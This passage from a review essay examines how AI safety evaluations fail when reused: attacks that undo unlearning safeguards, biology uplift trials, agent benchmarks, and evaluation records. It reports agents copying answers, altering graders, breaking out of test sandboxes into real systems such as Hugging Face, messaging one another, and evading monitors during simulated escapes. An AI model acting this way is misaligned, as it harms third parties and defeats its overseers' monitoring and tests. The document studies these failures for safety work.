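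These rates count an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 96 settings works, so false alarms may inflate them too. But a single setting, chosen in advance using other requests, succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM. The results for TAR are less certain. The paper gives the success rate against TAR on HarmBench as 33% in one place and 77% in another, for what appears to be the same test. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copies of TAR with shorter simulated attacks than its designers had used, which may have made those copies weaker.

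These two 2026 papers show that a safeguard can withstand 26 attacks of one kind and remain vulnerable to another kind that requires fewer resources. But they measured refusals, while the WMDP results for TAR concern knowledge, so they don't show that an attacker can recover the biology answers TAR suppressed.

### Hosted models and filtered training data

The strongest defence of RMU is that many models are not open-weight. If a company hosts the model, attackers can't train it on ten examples or interfere with its internal activity, so the original result still matters. Hosting also lets the company follow Li and colleagues' recommendation to offer the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved users, such as virologists and security researchers, who need the knowledge for legitimate work.

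Even for hosted models, the original tests were too optimistic. Łucki and colleagues found text that raised the RMU model's accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9% when placed before the exam questions. They explain that RMU adds noise to the model's activity, which standard GCG handles badly. GCG therefore failed in the original evaluation partly because the attack was weak, much as spoiled gradients made some image defences look robust. Finding the text required the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for a hosted model, but somebody could search on a public copy of the same model and then use the text on the hosted one.

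For open-weight models, a more promising approach is to keep the hazardous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

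The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood in the same study. This result also supports the conclusion about RMU, because it shows how slowly a model learns this material when it really lacks it. In the notation of the privacy standard, filtering produces $A(D\setminus F)$ directly, with an automatic filter selecting $F$.

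Filtering can't help with models that developers have already released, and the models in this study were far smaller than the leading ones. The filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard added after training could partly compensate for this, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied it with documents. A filtered model's low exam score is therefore good evidence about what the model knows, but little evidence about what it can do when given documents.

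### Testing the version an attacker would build

Developers have often tested only the version of an open-weight model that they release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that recent releases reported how often the model refuses unsafe requests, although a determined attacker can train the refusals away. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that developers comprehensively test open-weight models with the safeguards removed, and reports that Meta generally gives no figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues still described testing only the original version as common.

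OpenAI took a different approach before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company built the harmful versions they feared an attacker might make. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. Extra training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming general ability. The researchers then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

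The biology results show how much a test of the released version can miss. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The modified model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The hacking version barely improved, mainly because the original had never refused those exercises. The original failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early. Testing the released version would therefore have led to much the same conclusion about hacking.

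Overall, the modified models performed below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified biology model was generally slightly more capable than the other open-weight models compared. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

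This suited the new setting much better than a refusal rate did, but it does not set an upper limit on what attackers can achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings in their work, including small training sets and simple supporting software. They did not modify the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. They also caution against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, because small steps could eventually add up to cross a dangerous threshold. Their conclusion applies to one model and its rivals in mid-2025, and developers have since released more capable open-weight models.

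OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that cut. This doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, because halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it. But a developer can't assume a filter has worked and has to test the trained model, preferably after trying to teach it what the filter removed.

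## Biology knowledge tests used to predict what novices can do in a laboratory

Exams such as WMDP measure what a model knows about hazardous subjects. Developers and governments also want to know whether someone with little training could use that knowledge to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Written tests have often served as evidence of this, although they involve no people and no laboratory. In February 2026, researchers published a randomised trial that measured what novices could actually do.

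### Why developers turned to written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a written test made up of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the VCT and a similar benchmark, LAB-Bench, as tests of factual knowledge and short tasks in a structured digital setting.

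The leading developers have published safety plans that require them to check new models for dangerous abilities. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure. Evaluators identify a way in which a model could cause harm, design safer proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as delaying the release. A written test is a convenient proxy because evaluators can repeat it quickly on every new model without handling anything dangerous.

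### When a proxy rules a danger in or out

Let $P$ mean that the model succeeds at the proxy and $D$ that it can do the dangerous task. A failed proxy rules the danger out only if

$$\text{not }P\;\Rightarrow\;\text{not }D,$$

which means that the skill tested is necessary for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart make this the condition for a valid proxy, and point out that it breaks down if there is another route to the dangerous task that the evaluators did not anticipate. They think evaluators could justify the assumption for misuse by people, provided they understand the possible routes as well as an attacker would.

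Passing a proxy test establishes the danger only if the tested skill is sufficient for it ($P\Rightarrow D$). A test can meet this condition without meeting the one for ruling the danger out, which is that the skill is necessary, and the reverse is also possible. For example, someone who can't tell red from green may be unable to do a certain job, but good eyesight doesn't qualify anyone for it.

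Biology tests have a further complication, because the model answers the questions but a person does the laboratory work. The person has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the instructions by hand. They could also have looked much of the information up. What matters for risk is therefore the uplift, the difference that the model makes:

$$\text{uplift}=\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{AI and internet})-\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{internet only}).$$

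A written test estimates neither probability. Barnett and Thiergart say in their other paper on evaluations that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues measured both probabilities. They recruited people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. All received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

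For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no protocols and no human guidance. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

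The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their scores on written biology tests, including the VCT, and report that frontier models were outperforming experts on such tests. Experts average about 22% on the VCT, while three Anthropic models from 2026, newer than those in the trial, scored between 55% and 59%.

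Developers were already treating models of this generation as potentially dangerous. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* rated a model related to o3 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

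In the trial, the AI group finished the core tasks slightly less often than the internet group.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

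Each P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large in the AI group's favour if AI had no effect. Only the result for regular attenders is below the usual threshold of 0.05. That result is weaker evidence than a P value below 0.05 would normally be, because it is one of several comparisons and leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

Hong and colleagues added the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished. It combines all five tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, but the results suggest that the models helped people to get started and make progress.

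### Five finishers against four

The main result is based on the nine people who finished, five in the internet group and four in the AI group. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, instead of four.

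The predicted completion rates were therefore much too high, but the predicted effect of AI is harder to rule out. Both pairs of figures imply that AI would slightly more than double the completion rate, and the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 includes both a doubling and a fall of three quarters.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and it depends heavily on how many people succeed. Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed 13 finishers for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

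Low completion rates can also hide a real benefit on a single task. In the internet group, 42 people succeeded at cell culture, and five of them (12%) finished all three core tasks. In the AI group, 53 people succeeded at cell culture. If 12% of them had also finished all three tasks, the group would have had about six finishers, and a trial of this size could not distinguish six from five.

### A false alarm about novices

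Reusing a test in a new setting can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The models scored at expert level on the written tests, but about 95% of the novices who used them in the laboratory did not finish. The scores therefore overstated the danger if they were taken to mean that such novices would usually succeed. The trial does not rule out that the models helped, and its best estimate is that they helped a little.

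Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the written scores and the laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. An expert can also spot a bad answer that a novice may miss. On the molecular cloning task, the models often gave wrong recommendations. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to ask for the right ones.

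The participants also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

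Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People's impressions of how much AI helps are evidently a poor substitute for measuring its effect against a comparison group.

### Carrying the trial into late 2026

The trial's result also depends on its setting. Participants used models from mid-2025, so it would be a mistake to quote the result as evidence that current models are safe. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and developers have since released several more capable generations. A model that makes fewer mistakes would remove one of the obstacles the novices faced, but they would still lack practice.

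How much a model helps depends on the user as well as the model. The same model might help a trained biologist more than a novice, because the biologist can correct its errors, or less, if the biologist already knows the answers. We can't tell which from the trial. Novices are also becoming more used to working with AI, and Hong and colleagues expect them to become better at getting help from it.

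The tasks were easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. They were harder in others, because participants worked alone, had only eight weeks, and could not study the tasks between sessions. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 is for the average effect among similar people using similar models, so a skilled team could gain more from a model released a year later.

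Some later trials used newer models but measured plans instead of laboratory work. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. The wiki article *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for users of an earlier Claude model and 11.6 for people with only the internet. If these second-hand figures are right, they show a much clearer benefit than the laboratory trial did. But avoiding errors in a protocol is a proxy for carrying it out, and many of Hong and colleagues' participants got stuck at the practical stage.

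### How developers combine the evidence

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was combining written tests with exercises that involve people. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage and to use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial resemble the people described in CB-1, so the trial is relevant to that threshold but provides little evidence about CB-2.

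Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, compared with 22% for experts. It also passed Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two longer virology tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards. Because the model passes these tests, its scores can no longer rule out the danger. The scores also barely distinguish recent models. On Anthropic's updated version of the VCT, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%, but on the older version Opus 5 led 59% to 56%.

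Anthropic plans to drop another automated test, on designing DNA, because it doubts that the results meaningfully predict whether a design would work. The automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and accept some that would fail in practice, so neither passing nor failing the test shows whether a model is dangerous.

The exercises with people address some of these gaps but have their own weaknesses. In one, experts used Mythos 5.1 to develop catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist rated it 0. In another exercise, five teams used the model to solve a defensive problem. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialist biologists from those of generalists, which suggests that the model made up for much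 of the expertise the generalists lacked. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team attempted the task without it, and Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason to distrust such impressions.

The exercises support one of Hong and colleagues' explanations. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors forward.

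Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's reason was that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of the model's expert exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging whether an idea was new.

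Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but he thinks Anthropic should say what score would have crossed the threshold. He is also not convinced that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The first objection is fair, because when a dozen kinds of evidence feed into an overall judgement, outsiders can't easily check whether worse results would have changed the company's decision.

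### The case for precaution

A developer can justify safeguards by saying that it can't rule out serious uplift and that waiting for proof could be disastrous. It doesn't have to claim that a written test score predicts what novices will do. Anthropic takes roughly this position on CB-1, saying it is difficult to be fully confident that a model has passed the threshold but treating its models as though they have.

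The trial gives some support to this position. Its results don't rule out that AI more than doubled the completion rate, and even a small increase matters if one success could kill many people. Better evidence also arrives slowly. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and a developer deciding on a release can't wait that long for each new model.

But precaution can hinder people doing legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its cautious safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, while still blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an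 attacker. Biomedical researchers who need more access can apply for Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

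## Capability tests built for question answering, used on agents that act

The biology exams test a model's answers to questions, as most early capability tests did. A tester sends the model questions, compares its replies with an answer key and reports the share that were right. This procedure relies on the assumptions that only the final answer needs grading, that the test affects nothing outside it, and that the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. All three are reasonable for a model that writes one reply to one question.

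Developers now run capability tests on agents, which may issue thousands of commands before they finish a task. A command can change a file, look up the answer or reach another computer, and a long task gives the agent many chances to work out that it is being tested. Yet most agent benchmarks report only the share of tasks passed. An agent can reach the right result in a way its testers would not have accepted, just as it can refuse in words while making a forbidden tool call.

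### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers should read the logs as well as the scores. A log records the instructions and tools an agent started with, each step it took, any reasoning it wrote down, and how the grader judged the result. The researchers read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks, then compared the problems they found with published reports from government institutes and evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

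Some scores were too high because agents did not solve the tasks as intended. Web agents given factual questions to research found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Agents working on hacking exercises found published solutions. Others, asked to fix bugs in an old version of some software, found a later version in the project's history with the fix already in it. Some agents changed the code that graded them.

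Other scores were too low. In many agent evaluations, tool-use errors account for at least half of failed tasks. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, a scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. UK government researchers found that a hacking test had counted refusals as failures, so a model that could do the task but refused looked incapable of it. For a safety decision, that mistake is worse than an inflated score, because a jailbreak could remove the refusal.

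An accurate score can also omit what matters most, which is how much harm a failure causes. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole project branch both score zero on the task. Some customer service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

### An airline test with 25 flawed tasks

The main worked example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. An agent acts as an airline's customer service representative in 50 tasks. It talks to a customer played by another model, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow a written policy. The usual score, pass^5, is the share of tasks that the agent would complete in all of five attempts. If $p_i$ is its chance of completing task $i$ on one attempt, and there are $T$ tasks, then

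$$\text{pass}^5=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i^5.$$

This is a strict measure. An agent that completes every task 80% of the time scores only about 33%.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that more capable models failed more often than less capable ones, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. They then used two judge models to look for failures that the benchmark seemed to have caused, and checked each task by hand.

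A review of the 50 tasks found flaws in 25. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy didn't allow, so an agent failed by following its instructions. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these 25 tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the agents failed the flawed tasks almost every time, scoring about 1.6% on them.

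The judges in this search looked only at failed runs, so they would have missed any task that agents passed by mistake. Correcting for those would have lowered the scores. But a separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on the same list, so the finding doesn't rest on one group's reading of the policy.

Even the corrected score did not show how often an agent gave in when a customer pressed it to break the airline's policy, which happened in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

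### Token limits and the software around the model

An agent's score depends on the model, on how much text it may read and write, and on its scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. In one hacking evaluation, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. An analysis of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, found that a better scaffold could raise a leading model's performance by up to 20%.

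Limits on length also matter, because a test that stops an agent early records a failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of multi-step cyberattacks in which performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, up to 50 million. If an agent scored 20% with a limit of one million tokens and gained ten percentage points from each tenfold increase, it would score about 37% with 50 million.

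The lower figure is correct for that model with that scaffold and that limit. It becomes misleading when a developer uses it to judge what a well-funded attacker could do, because, like an attack success rate, it is only a lower bound.

### Objections to reading logs

One reply is that testers should fix their benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The airline test supports their doubt, since people found its flaws only by reading what the agents had done.

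Most people use a benchmark to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, so it matters how the agent succeeded. An agent that copied the answers may fail when there are none to copy. Another reply is that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded, which is fair if the test is meant to record a result.

The best-supported objection is that few people can read logs that run to a million tokens, and the judge models testers use instead make mistakes. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged 35 as flawed, and people agreed about 23 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and people agreed about 24. These figures suggest that judge models miss few flawed tasks but raise many false alarms, so they are useful for choosing which logs a person should read, but not for counting flaws without human review.

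### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Designers of question-answering tests had no need to contain the model, because a wrong answer can't damage anyone's computer. Hacking tests for agents do need containment, and it failed several times in the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure the most they could do. The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Instead, they left the test environment and took solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

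OpenAI had considered the environment "highly isolated", and the models had no direct access to the internet. The company had assumed its barriers would hold, but it was testing how well the models behind them could defeat software defences.

A longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed in August. Before the incident, the company's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. Agents stuck on those tasks kept trying increasingly risky approaches. They also found a way to leave each other messages, although most were meant to work alone, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198. The messages undermined the measurement as well as the security, because agents that share discoveries are no longer making separate attempts.

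The grading also contributed to the intrusion. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating. But some had read the public version of the grader, which also checks how an agent found its answer, and they continued the intrusion to satisfy that check. OpenAI's own version checked only the answer, so the agents gained nothing from the extra effort, and anyone looking only at the scores would have counted the cheated answers as successes. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

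OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. The company found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitoring would catch future incidents, because OpenAI had improved it using lessons from this one. People might also have acted sooner even without the monitoring. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

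OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 transcripts. Two of the three organisations had not known about the access until Anthropic told them. The incidents are good evidence for reading logs, since a benchmark score would not have revealed any of them.

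Anthropic's mistake was different from OpenAI's. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its evaluation partner, had left access on. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm and suspended all hacking tests that could reach the public internet.

UK AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and relied on them to stay within their instructions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents used this access to act against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and resumed most of its work about two months later with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of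 how it designs tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

Switching off safeguards and allowing internet access make a containment failure more harmful, but a test that does neither may understate the danger. The incidents don't show how often the same models would do this in ordinary products. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) nevertheless attributes the incidents to the models' behaviour as well as lax security, citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

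### Agents that suspect a test

In 96% of runs of one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, its results don't show how it will act in ordinary use, when it may not suspect one.

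A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. The best evidence comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026), which studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change how well they did.

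The agents' beliefs about the evaluation's purpose did affect their success rates. Telling them the true purpose and telling them a false one shifted those rates substantially in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. So test results can fail to carry over to ordinary use by making an agent look less safe than it is.

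A newer model may be more sensitive. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave agents a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its grading, which suggests that its low rates on obvious traps are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

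AISI's other findings matter for log analysis, which relies partly on what agents write as they reason. When agents can do more without writing, there is less reasoning to read. Taylor and colleagues report in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many properties that let people monitor agents are weakening. For example, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes.

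An agent's actions still appear in the log, but a monitor that sees only those actions may miss an escape attempt. AISI asked models to break out of simulated test environments while such a monitor watched. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

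## Documentation and validation that would have caught these failures

Most of the evaluations in these cases worked reasonably well in the settings they were designed for. People relied on them elsewhere without noticing what had changed, or without checking whether it mattered. A written record of an evaluation's assumptions can help later users notice a change, and a check before reuse can show whether the change matters.

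### What a record should contain

To compare the design setting with a new one, a later user needs seven entries:

- **Intended decision:** what the result was meant to inform, such as opening a chatbot to the public.
- **Threat model:** in particular, the attacker's access and number of attempts.
- **Data collection:** where the test inputs came from, when, and how the testers chose any comparison data.
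- **System configuration:** the model version, its instructions, tools and language, and any limits on length.
- **Grader validation:** the text on which people checked the grader, and how often it missed harm or raised false alarms.
- **Known exclusions:** what the designers chose not to test.
- **Voiding conditions:** changes after which nobody should rely on the result without a new test.

The voiding conditions are the most useful entry for a reader in a hurry, who can check them without understanding the rest of the test. The table shows a record for WMDP, an exam on hazardous knowledge, as Li and colleagues used it on a model that had undergone unlearning.

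| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Intended decision | Whether a company can offer the altered model to the public through its own service |
| Threat model | Outsiders send prompts and see only the output |
| Data collection | Expert-written multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, compared with 122 unpublished questions |
| System configuration | Yi-34B after an early version of RMU, with no further training |
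| Grader validation | An answer key; guessing scores 25%. Classifiers reading the model's internal activity recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance |
| Known exclusions | Attackers who can train the model |
| **Voiding condition (stops the reuse)** | **People outside the company can download or change the parameters** |

The last line rules out treating a low exam score as evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Li and colleagues gave this warning themselves, but anyone who sees only the score will miss it, so the voiding condition has to appear wherever people quote the score.

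### Declared assumptions, checklists and automatic records

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They list ten assumptions, three about existing models and seven about forecasting future ones. For an existing model, the developer would have to show that it had considered every relevant route to harm, that its proxy tasks were valid, and that its testers had drawn out the model's full abilities. Outside experts would review these arguments, and development would stop if the experts found them inadequate.

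Barnett and Thiergart admit that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. For example, forecasts depend on warning signs appearing long enough before a dangerous ability for testers to catch them, but nobody can predict how long that gap will be. Applying their rule strictly could halt much of today's most advanced development. A regulator could instead adopt a milder part of the proposal, that an evaluation with unjustified assumptions supports no conclusion beyond the tasks in the test.

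Yu and colleagues offer a 37-item checklist for benchmark designers. One item asks designers to document excluded risks and assumptions about use. Its examples include "English text only" and no use of tools, the two limits that mattered when people applied English chat refusal rates to agents and other languages. Yu and colleagues tried the checklist on AIR 2024, a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies. The benchmark fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. It only partly met the item on exclusions, although its designers had validated their judge against human verdicts.

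A test's designers know best what they left out, but they can't foresee every later use. The developer who reuses the test knows the new setting, so Barnett and Thiergart are right to propose that the developer should have to justify using it there. Their proposal will work much better if the designers have also completed something like Yu and colleagues' checklist.

Both proposals require people to write more documents. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents software that assembles records from existing public sources. The software traces each score to its benchmark, subset and metric. It flags missing settings and gaps in the documentation, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and compares scores from different sources.

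This makes records easier to produce, but the details it checks for reproducibility, such as the prompt template and the randomness of the answers, mainly help someone repeat a test. A repeatable test can still be unsuited to its new setting. Anyone who reran AutoAttack on DiffPure with the original configuration would have got a similarly misleading figure.

### How many clean results support which claim

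Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, links the size of a test to what a developer may claim from it. Suppose a regulator is deciding between two possibilities: the model produces harm at an unacceptable rate $p$, or at a lower, acceptable rate $rp$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harm, the regulator should multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

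The chatbot had no failures on 300 requests. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, $\Lambda_0$ is about 0.22, so the odds that the chatbot is safe rise by a factor of about 4.5. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, $\Lambda_0$ is about 0.86 and the odds hardly change.

Kaur turns this formula into a "claims ladder", which gives the number of clean results needed for each claim. The table shows part of it, again with the acceptable rate set at half the unacceptable rate.

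| Claim | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds move towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model at the unacceptable rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds move by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds move by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row applies depends on the decision. If a regulator starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the evidence has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to test for a harm rate of 1% but far too few for 0.01%. Even that lower rate may be too high if the harm is catastrophic.

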